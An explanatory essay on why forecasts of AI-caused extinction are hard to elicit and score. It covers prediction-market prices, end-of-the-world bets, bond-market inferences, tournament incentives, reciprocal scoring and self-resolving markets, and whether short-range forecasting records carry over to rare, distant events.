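Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction by AI is highly likely, designed a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. Manifold will cancel it in 2027, so traders are betting on the price at which they can resell their shares before then. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post from about early 2025, compares this market's price of 13% with 5% on an ordinary market for the same event. In September 2024, the related questions listed under Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed the two markets at 12% and 7%.

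Both gaps are in the direction you would expect from the missing payout. If Yudkowsky's version showed what traders believed, the ordinary market behaved as though w was between about 0.35 and 0.55. That assumption probably gives his version too much credit. People who share his views may be more likely to find his question, as the post points out. His design also removes the reward for holding "no" until 2030, so no final payment pulls an inflated price back down.

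Prices for later dates are no easier to interpret. In mid-2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. Metaculus has a similar question, lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and another that depends on the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*

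| Question | Platform and date | Forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2100? | Manifold, June 2026 | 14% | 814 |
| Will AI reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100? | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2% | 76 |
| Will humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause? | Metaculus, October 2025 | 1% | 1,800 |
| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | Metaculus, October 2024 | 1% | 70 |

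The first two questions are about nearly the same event, yet one forecast is seven times the other. A "yes" pays nothing on either platform, so the missing payout can't fully explain the gap. On Manifold, traders who think 14% is too high have to tie up play money for decades to bet against it. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck writes that even "no" holders can earn more elsewhere, and that these prices "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's currency.

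*Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that the Manifold prices for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%. The post concludes that traders see little danger between 2060 and 2150, but they may equally have had no reason to work out how the probabilities for those dates differ.

The 1% forecasts also hide a lot of disagreement. In January 2025, when the general extinction question had 1,285 forecasters, jzima's page showed a spread from 0.1% to 8% around the 1% median. On the AGI question, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* later found the forecast at 7%.

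A bet on an AI disaster may not pay out even if most people survive. Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025. Yudkowsky commented there that in most such cases AI kills everyone, so the market was really about the narrower case of AI killing half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement".

### Records that only survivors keep

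In an invented example, AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone by 2036. Ann forecasts 0% and Ben forecasts 20%. Across 1,000 copies of this world, humanity survives in about 800, and in each of those Ann has a perfect Brier score of 0 while Ben has 0.04. Averaged over all 1,000 copies, Ann would score 0.2 and Ben 0.16, so Ben is the better forecaster. But Ben scores better than Ann only in the copies where everyone dies, so nobody will ever see him ahead.

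Ann gave survival a 100% chance and Ben gave it 80%, so survival is only slight evidence for Ann's forecast, favouring it by 1.25 to 1. A leaderboard shows only that Ann came first. If the platform asked every year whether AI would kill everyone that year, and the true risk was 2% each time, humanity would have a two-in-three chance of surviving twenty rounds. If it did, and Ann had forecast no risk each year, she would have twenty perfect scores.

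Scoring these questions can distort other forecasts if a platform gives more weight to people with good records, as Metaculus does. The effect is small on a site with thousands of ordinary questions, since a forecaster who says 2% on each extinction question scores only 0.0004 points worse per question than one who says zero. If most of the questions were about extinction, the people who always said zero would rank highest.

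### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan is proud of his perfect record in public bets. In January 2017 he bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world. A win would add to that record, but nobody would be left to read about a loss. Because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended, Caplan paid him $100 in advance. Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

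In general, the optimist pays X now and the pessimist repays Y after T years if the world survives. Let i be the interest rate, after inflation, at which the two would otherwise exchange money now for money later. The pessimist breaks even if X(1 + i)^T equals (1 − p)Y, so the probability of doom implied by the bet is

p = 1 − X(1 + i)^T / Y.

People should want the pessimist's side if they think catastrophe is more likely than the break-even probability, and the optimist's if they think it is less likely. The break-even probability depends heavily on the interest rate. Over thirteen years, Caplan's terms imply 50% at zero interest, 35% at 2%, 17% at 4%, and about 0% at 5.5%, because $100 invested at that last rate would double anyway. Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

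Yudkowsky's side of the bet is even less informative. In a comment under Caplan's post, he wrote that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The terms required Caplan to mention this motive when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky also said the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of belief. Another commenter reported a 2008 bet in which Yudkowsky received $10 and agreed to pay $1,000 if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives.

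The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world. This objection undermines the formula. Someone who can borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 4% will owe $167 after thirteen years, compared with $200 under Caplan's terms, and will repay neither if everyone is dead. They should prefer the bank whether they put the chance of doom at 5% or 95%. If they take Caplan's terms anyway, they either can't get the loan or want something other than money.

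Both reasons applied to a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. In 2024 a donor named Vasco sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Vasco or an organisation Vasco chooses. This repayment amounts to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Vasco expected shares to return 5% a year, and at that rate the bet implies a 40% chance of extinction.

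A commenter argued that Colbourn would be strictly better off borrowing the €10,000 and repaying about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because he lacked a steady income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might go above 15%. He said his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger.

We can infer just as little about Vasco's beliefs from his side of the bet. He put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, but the bet was worth taking if he expected to receive at least 60% of the repayment. He would have broken even with a 40% chance of extinction and certain repayment otherwise, or with no chance of extinction and a 40% chance of default. In the comments, other people offered to bet against Colbourn, some for up to six figures, but nobody found a reliable way to guarantee payment. Colbourn had heard that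 a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. A pessimist could deposit the repayment with a third party, but would then lose the use of more money than the bet brings in.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a bet Caplan made in 2026, on his 2017 terms, with a Greg Colburn, apparently the same person as Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. At 4% interest, accepting those terms implies a chance of doom above 41%. Caplan thinks AI doomers who took their own view seriously would borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and he added that he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. Colbourn's comments on the earlier bet suggest why they might not. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, expected to live with his debts if he was wrong, and wanted to use the money to make doom less likely.

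### Tickets to a shelter

In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes tickets that people could buy now and that would stay valuable until just before a catastrophe. Each ticket would admit its holder to a refuge, such as a converted mine, stocked with years of food and permanently staffed by people who could survive there. Organisers would auction the right to stay on particular future dates, and the price for a given date would rise as traders became more worried about it.

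The price would also change with interest rates, incomes and the local economy. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with an equally plain hotel that offers little protection, and measures the price of a refuge ticket in hotel tickets. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that could supply 36 people for four years, at under $14,000 per person per year.

Suppose a week in the hotel is worth $1,000 to a buyer, and a place in the refuge during a disaster is worth another $1 million. If the buyer pays $3,000 for a refuge ticket, three times the price of a hotel ticket, then $2,000 of that is for protection, which implies a 0.2% chance of needing it. But if the buyer expects the refuge to let them in only half the time, the same price implies a 0.4% chance. The price depends on the product of the risk, the chance of getting in and the value of surviving in a ruined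 world, and nobody knows the last two.

Readers of Hanson's blog doubted that ticket holders would be let in. One expected the people in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as a war looked likely. Hanson answered that the market could still compare policies. Tickets could be valid only if a government adopts a certain programme, and doubts about admission would largely cancel out in the comparison unless they depended on the programme. The comparison would still have the usual problem of conditional markets, that a government may adopt a programme because it already sees danger.

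*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* objects that traders who overestimate the danger slowly lose money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Prices could therefore stay too low for as long as anyone is able to check them. A more basic problem with AI is that a mine might protect people from a pandemic that somebody made with AI, but probably not from a superintelligent system that was trying to kill them. The more likely such an attack is, the less a ticket to the mine is worth.

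### Reading the bond market

If many investors expected AI to kill everyone, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard equation for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here g is the growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and ρ is how much they discount the future. A yearly risk of extinction raises ρ by roughly the same amount. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, so if investors shared it, real rates should be about one percentage point higher. The median expert's 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would add less than a tenth of a point, even if every such catastrophe caused extinction.

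Faster growth raises the rate too, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect utopia, doom or a mixture. Rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a blog post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong about it.

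*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average fall could mean that investors cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty lasting falls of that size would add up to almost three points, nearly three times the yearly risk in Hubinger's forecast. A lower perceived risk of extinction is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall in yields.

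There are other explanations. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca, whose model has safe interest rates falling to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Investors may also save more because AI makes their future less certain. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields moved in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and in the opposite direction after releases of closed models. The overall effect may therefore be small.

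Andrews and Farboodi also show why more data of the ordinary kind won't help. If extinction before 2050 has probability p, it multiplies the price of every asset that pays only in 2050 by 1 − p, and this factor cancels when an investor compares two such assets. A "no" contract on extinction is one of these assets and pays exactly what a safe bond pays, so in theory its price adds no information about extinction to the bond's price. Investors can only get information by comparing payments at different dates, and those comparisons are also affected by growth, uncertainty and everything else that moves interest rates.

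### Prizes for coming first

Even when a question can resolve either way, a contest may reward a dishonest forecast, because many tournaments pay only the people with the best scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance.

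Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster against 30 others in a five-question tournament. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them. With ten or more questions, distorting one answer helped much less.

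More questions don't always restore honesty, though. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found that a forecaster who knows far more than the rest gains by moving towards everyone else's answers. If the others all say 50% and the leader knows the chance is 90%, reporting about 70% on every question gives up some accuracy but protects the lead. Two contestants stay roughly honest if each thinks they could win and neither knows much about what the other will report.

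A prize for first place could produce forecasts that are too high as well as too low when the question is about an AI catastrophe that most people would survive. If everyone else says 2%, someone who says 60% will win if the catastrophe happens. If the question is about extinction, no one can collect a prize for a high forecast, so only the incentive to forecast too low remains. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always reward honesty. They propose a lottery in which better scores give forecasters a better chance of winning, but no one would be alive to hold it after an extinction.

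### How much forecasters care about the score

These incentives matter only to people who respond to them. Astral Codex Ten points out that many people have made Metaculus forecasts for 2100 and beyond, although they can hardly expect a reward. It suggests asking forecasters with good short-range records to answer such questions for free or for a flat fee. Sempere and Lawsen also describe forecasters who work long, mostly unpaid hours.

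The Metaculus median for extinction is 1%. It would be zero if every forecaster were maximizing a score, but the scoring could still be lowering the forecasts. A crowd that believed the chance was 9%, but gave a tenth of the normal weight to the score it would receive if the answer were yes, would also report 1%.

The gain from lying is also tiny. If w is zero, a forecaster who believes 10% and says so has an expected Brier penalty of 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.009, which they could avoid by answering zero. For a question about 2100, that gain matters only if they are still alive, the platform still exists and they still care. If the chance of all three is one in a thousand, the expected gain is 0.000009, and a little pride in answering honestly would outweigh it.

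But careful work earns no more than lying does, so forecasters are likely to cut back on effort more than on honesty. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a new user could reach the site's top 100 within a few months under its 2021 points system by copying the community median on every question. They doubted many people would enjoy this for long. Still, some of the 1,800 forecasters on the extinction question may have done little more than look at the existing number.

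The best available comparison is with the 2022 tournament, which rewarded forecasters for predicting each other's answers about the distant future, so their payment didn't depend on what happened later. If Metaculus forecasts were low mainly because a yes can't pay out, the tournament's forecasts should have been higher. But for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about a fifth of the 2% on Metaculus, and only the AI experts' 3% was higher. The tournament's forecasters were different people, answering three years earlier, and their reward had problems of its own. Even so, superforecasters and experts in the same tournament, under the same rewards, differed eightfold, which is more than either group differed from Metaculus.

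## Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

An organiser can't reward forecasters for correctly predicting extinction, but can reward them for predicting what other good forecasters will say about it, since those answers are available within days. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for doing this. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams with no contact between them. Everyone answers the same question, and the organiser pays each forecaster based on the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median, with more money for a smaller distance.

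Suppose a forecaster is asked whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 and expects the other team's median to be 8%. Under ordinary scoring, a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by answering zero. If the forecaster is right about the other team's median, reciprocal scoring penalizes an answer of zero by 0.08², or 0.0064, and doesn't penalize an answer of 8%.

Squared distance, like the Brier score, gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate when probabilities are small. An organiser could fix this by measuring the distance in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty at any small probability. This wouldn't work for scoring forecasts against real outcomes, which count as 0 or 1 and so have infinite log-odds.

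### When an honest answer earns the most

Karger and colleagues use a simple model to show how the method can encourage honesty. Let θ be the correct forecast. A forecaster who puts in effort e gets a clue x, which equals θ on average and has variance 1/e, so more effort gives a more precise clue. The forecaster cares about being right, with strength α, and about the prize, with strength π. If they report f and the average report is m, their payoff is

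−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e),

where C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best report is

f = [α × (own estimate of θ) + π × (expected value of m)] / (α + π).

This is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. (The paper's formula omits the division by α + π, which makes the weights sum to one.) A forecaster who knows nothing except the clue will estimate θ at x. If they expect others to report honestly, they will also expect the average report to be x. Both quantities being averaged then equal x, so the forecaster's best answer is x, their honest estimate.

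The prize also encourages effort. In a large crowd of honest forecasters, a forecaster who puts in effort e has an expected squared distance of 1/e from both the truth and the average report. Each forecaster so chooses e to minimise (α + π)/e + C(e). If C(e) = ce, the best choice is e = √((α + π)/c). A prize that matters three times as much to forecasters as being right (π = 3α) therefore doubles their effort and halves the variance of their errors.

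However, the model assumes that forecasters start with no idea of the answer. The result changes if they have all seen the same published estimate. Let w be the weight that a forecaster's own evidence deserves, with the rest going to the published figure. An honest forecast moves a fraction w of the way from the published figure towards the forecaster's own evidence. If everyone tries to maximise their payoff, the best report moves only

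αw / (α + π(1 − w))

of the way. Suppose the published figure is 5%, the forecaster's own evidence points to 25%, and the two deserve equal weight. The forecaster believes 15%, but if π is three times α, the best report is 9%. If forecasters care only about the prize, they all report 5%, and the organiser learns nothing. The participants in the 2022 tournament had a figure like this in their background material.

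### Agreeing without doing the work

Forecasters can also win the prize by all being lazy in the same way. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three give the same answer. If Bob and Charlie are going to say zero, Anna loses the prize by saying anything else, so three answers of zero are stable. Three answers of 100 million or three of 500 million are just as stable.

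Karger and colleagues rule out outcomes in which forecasters skip the modelling by assuming that Anna always does it, that Bob and Charlie know somebody will, and that the prize is large enough to justify the effort. They also assume everyone believes that people who do the modelling will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling themselves.

An organiser can make most of this plausible by recruiting conscientious people and paying them well. The belief that careful people will agree is much less plausible for AI catastrophe, since superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after months of discussion in 2022. Forecasters who can't guess what the other team will conclude from careful work may prefer to copy a well-known number. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues called it critical that teams not know each other's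 prior views. That is harder to arrange now, because anyone who joins a new panel can look up the 2022 medians.

Forecasters may also have a reason to ignore what they know. Suppose one of them has read an untranslated article that should change the forecast. Using it will increase that forecaster's reward only if the other team is likely to find it too. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. With a team of twelve, the chance is 28%. Even if someone finds the article, the team's median will barely move unless that person tells the others, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. Such teams don't solve the problem when the information is secret. An AI company's employee who has seen alarming test results, and knows that nobody on the other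 team has, would earn more by leaving them out of the forecast.

Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by hiding who is on which team or by using more than two teams.

### A test with real outcomes

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether people who try to match other people's forecasts are as accurate as people who try to predict what will happen. They asked online participants ten questions about 30 June, less than four weeks away, on topics such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid cases in India. They kept 1,284 participants after excluding those who rushed or failed basic checks.

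For each question, participants gave the five values they thought the true answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The 50% value was their central estimate. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three groups, each with five prizes of $100. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, another competed to be closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a lottery decided the winners in the third. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions and competed on ordinary accuracy.

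| Basis for the prize | People | Median error: central estimates | Median error: all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Real outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better. The lottery group's median is negative because a few very bad forecasters raised its average. On central estimates, people who tried to match the superforecasters did almost exactly as well as those who tried to match reality, and both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

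On the measure that used all five numbers, people who tried to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those who tried to match reality, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). This may be because they gave wider ranges, not because they knew less. The measure adds up the squared distance of each number from the true value, so it penalises wide ranges even when the uncertainty is justified. Their typical range was wider on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

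The experiment shows that rewarding people for matching good forecasters can produce about as much effort and accuracy as rewarding them based on real outcomes. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting superforecasters rather than each other. The superforecasters had a record on similar questions, and their prize in the study depended on real outcomes. Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting extinction, and a panel's prize on that question couldn't depend on the outcome.

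### Ranking Covid policies

Karger and colleagues' other study, from the summer of 2020, did use two teams that predicted each other. Each had about a dozen forecasters with excellent records, who spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated the deaths under eleven policies and two packages of policies. For each one, they assumed the government imposed it immediately and nothing else changed. They therefore didn't have to consider why the government had acted, a consideration that makes ordinary conditional forecasts misleading about treaties.

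The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). They thought a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would help most, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020, and that a $20 billion vaccine prize would help least.

Nobody can score this ranking, because nobody can observe the same autumn with and without each policy. Karger and colleagues point to the agreement between the teams and to later research. A study of 114 European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and other studies found little evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in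 their question was stricter than most real American ones. That is plausible, but when definitions differ this much between studies, the results that agree with the ranking are also weak evidence for it.

The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The pooled median for 2020 was about 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. The error was about twice the benefit that the teams expected from the best package. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year. The teams agreed closely, but that didn't make their totals accurate. Their ranking of the policies could still be right if they underestimated deaths under every policy by a similar amount.

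In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median, even if inaccurate, seemed a good guide to the other team's.

### Errors that both teams share

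Reciprocal scoring can make forecasters work harder, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose every clue in the model is too high by the same amount b. The average report is then also too high by b, so nobody's distance from the average changes, and the error doesn't reduce anyone's prize. A larger prize would make each clue more precise without reducing b.

The prize even discourages people who notice the mistake from correcting it. A forecaster might have good reasons to put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and expect everyone else to say 2%. If π is three times α, that forecaster's best report is (20% + 3 × 2%)/4, or 6.5%. A lone optimist among pessimists would likewise report a number higher than their own estimate. On a question with an observable outcome, an ordinary scoring rule would reward both of them for disagreeing.

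Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams may come from "shared misconceptions". They also wrote that nobody knows how quickly the link between accuracy in predicting other forecasters and accuracy in predicting events weakens as questions look further ahead. They proposed asking about other people's forecasts alongside every long-range question, then checking whether people's predictions in one year anticipated what forecasters thought a year or two later. That would show whether the method anticipates changes in expert opinion, but not whether expert opinion about extinction is right.

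A forecast from a reciprocally scored panel therefore deserves more trust than one from people who had no reason to try, mainly because it should contain fewer careless answers. Agreement between the two teams deserves much less weight, especially if their members have read the same arguments about AI.

### A market that settles itself

Rewarding people for agreeing with each other can distort their answers. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest, so they have no reason to choose their own favourites. Two methods from the 2000s were designed to get people to say what they really think. Peer prediction uses one person's answer to forecast another's, and pays the first person according to how good that forecast is. Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a guess at how others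 will answer, and pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people guessed. It relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) reports that tests of such methods have had mixed results.

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market that never needs an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the truth. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from a to q, when the last forecast is z, receives

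z × ln(q/a) + (1 − z) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)).

Suppose the market is at 5% and someone raises it to 10%. That person gains 0.036 if the last forecast is 12% and loses 0.032 if it is 3%.

A forecaster might try to mislead later forecasters, who see the earlier answers. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster believes the probability is 49%, and the only person left to forecast knows almost nothing. If the first person falsely reports 99%, the last person believes and repeats it. Under a simple payment for agreement, the lie scores −0.055, while honesty scores −0.693. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by paying the final k forecasters a flat fee. Everyone else knows that at least k more people, each with new evidence, will follow and correct a false report. An organiser who needs 20 people for the flat fee and wants about 80 others could set a 1% chance that forecasting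 closes after each forecast.

This design also makes laziness less attractive. If everyone repeats the same number, q equals a, and the formula pays nothing, except possibly to whoever moved the market to that number. Anna, Bob and Charlie could win the full prize by all saying zero, but in this market they would earn more by contributing information. Still, if everyone is repeating the same number, nobody gains by being the only one to stop.

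Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is stable too, if forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and each have some useful evidence. There must also be enough forecasters, and the number needed depends on how informative their evidence is. There is a limit on how far a forecaster can shift their own expectation of the last forecast. Each additional person multiplies that limit by 1 − δ, where δ measures the least informative person's evidence from 0 (useless) to 1 (decisive). At δ = 0.1, it takes 44 more people to make the limit a hundred times smaller. At δ = 0.01, it takes 459, more than twice as many as took part in the 2022 tournament.

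The proof also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. With enough independent evidence, the last forecast will be close to the truth. But if everyone has read the same mistaken paper, each new forecast repeats the mistake, and the market pays people for moving towards it. The market therefore has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring. Srinivasan and colleagues named tests with real forecasters as the most important next step.

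### Who predicted others best in 2022

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. This could be a reason to trust the lower numbers, because forecasters have to understand other people's arguments to predict what they will say, and people who understand both sides may have better judgment about who is right.

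A simpler explanation, which would apply to any topic, is that people in the majority find it easier to predict the group's view. Suppose, to use invented figures, that eight of ten forecasters put the risk at 1%, the other two put it at 20%, and all ten assume everyone else agrees with them. The eight predict the group's median exactly, and the two miss it by 19 percentage points. If the organiser had recruited eight worried people and two unworried ones, the worried people would have looked like the better judges.

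The tournament had the same kind of imbalance, since the superforecasters, who were less worried, outnumbered the AI experts by three to one on the question about extinction from AI. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried the others were. If those participants assumed that others thought as they did, that would also explain the overestimate.

The tournament's short-range questions give little evidence that people with lower estimates have better judgment in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had no significant correlation with estimates of long-run risk. If skill at predicting others were a strong sign of accuracy, the more accurate forecasters would probably have given lower estimates too. This check is indirect because it doesn't compare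 the two skills in the same people.

A fairer test would ask participants to predict each camp separately. Karger and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Scoblic and colleagues that identified four schools of thought in American debates about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. In a tournament on AI, participants could predict the median forecasts of the most worried quarter and the least worried quarter. People who assume that everyone thinks as they do would get at least one of these badly wrong. If those who predicted both medians well still gave low estimates of the risk, that would be better evidence for the low estimates than the 2022 result.

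## Whether a good record on short-range questions carries over

Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the usual reason for trusting one is the forecaster's record on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A reader who sides with the superforecasters because they have predicted elections, wars and prices well is making four assumptions:

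- some people really are better at short-range questions, and not just luckier;
- the same people are better at questions about events decades away;
- they judge very small probabilities as well as moderate ones;
- they are as good on AI as on other subjects.

### From months to decades

The evidence for short-range skill is strong. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers competed against more than 25,000 forecasters in the US intelligence tournament and won easily, beating even the intelligence analysts. Luck can't explain this, because the superforecasters picked in earlier seasons stayed ahead in the last one. But they showed this skill on tournament questions, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out are necessarily "highly constrained", with clear-cut terms that real problems lack.

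There is almost no evidence about how accurate forecasts are decades ahead, because the project's questions covered such short periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes extending methods based on track records to long-range questions as an open problem. Testing a 25-year forecast takes 25 years, so a forecaster can complete only one or two such tests in a career.

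Some good habits should help at any range, such as checking how often similar things have happened and changing one's mind when the facts change. But following the news closely helps much more with a question about next month than with one about 2075. Small errors in a growth rate also compound. Suppose something grows by 30% a year and a forecaster expects 20%. After one year the forecast is about 8% too low, which would barely affect the forecaster's score in a tournament. After 25 years the true figure is more than seven times the forecast.

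The first useful evidence on forecasts made more than a few years ahead will come in 2030, when the next set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one.

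### Checking very small probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective estimation. For AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to reason from and no agreed theory, so only subjective estimates remain. A forecaster's good record is a reason to trust those estimates only if it covers events about as unlikely as AI catastrophe.

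A good record on very small probabilities is very hard to build, partly because errors in them barely affect the Brier score. Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens the score by an average of 0.00008 per question, while the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench is about 300 times as large.

Counting events works better than comparing average scores, but it takes a lot of questions. If each event has probability p, the chance that none of n independent events happens is (1 − p)ⁿ.

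| Unrelated questions, all resolved as no | Chance of this if p is 1% | Chance of this if p is 0.1% | Support for 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 15 to 1 |

If 300 unrelated questions all resolve no, a 1% chance of yes on each looks unlikely, while 0.1% fits the result. Nobody has 300 such questions about AI. If somebody wrote them, they wouldn't be unrelated, because one breakthrough or one good safety technique could settle dozens at once. If the 300 questions fell into ten groups, and every question in a group resolved the same way, they would provide only as much evidence as ten unrelated questions. Even if each of those ten had a 1% chance of yes, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them resolved no.

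A single yes wouldn't necessarily expose an overconfident forecaster either. On each no, saying 0.1% instead of 1% improves the Brier score by 0.000099, which adds up to 0.030 over 299 questions. On the one yes, it worsens the score by 0.018. So with one yes in 300, the person who said 0.1% still has the better score. If the true chance is 1% per question, there is about a 20% chance of at most one yes in 300 questions, which would leave the worse forecaster ahead.

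Real forecasts of AI catastrophe are even harder to tell apart. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and the AI experts put it at 0.35%. If 2030 ends without one, that will barely favour the superforecasters, by a ratio of 1.003 to one.

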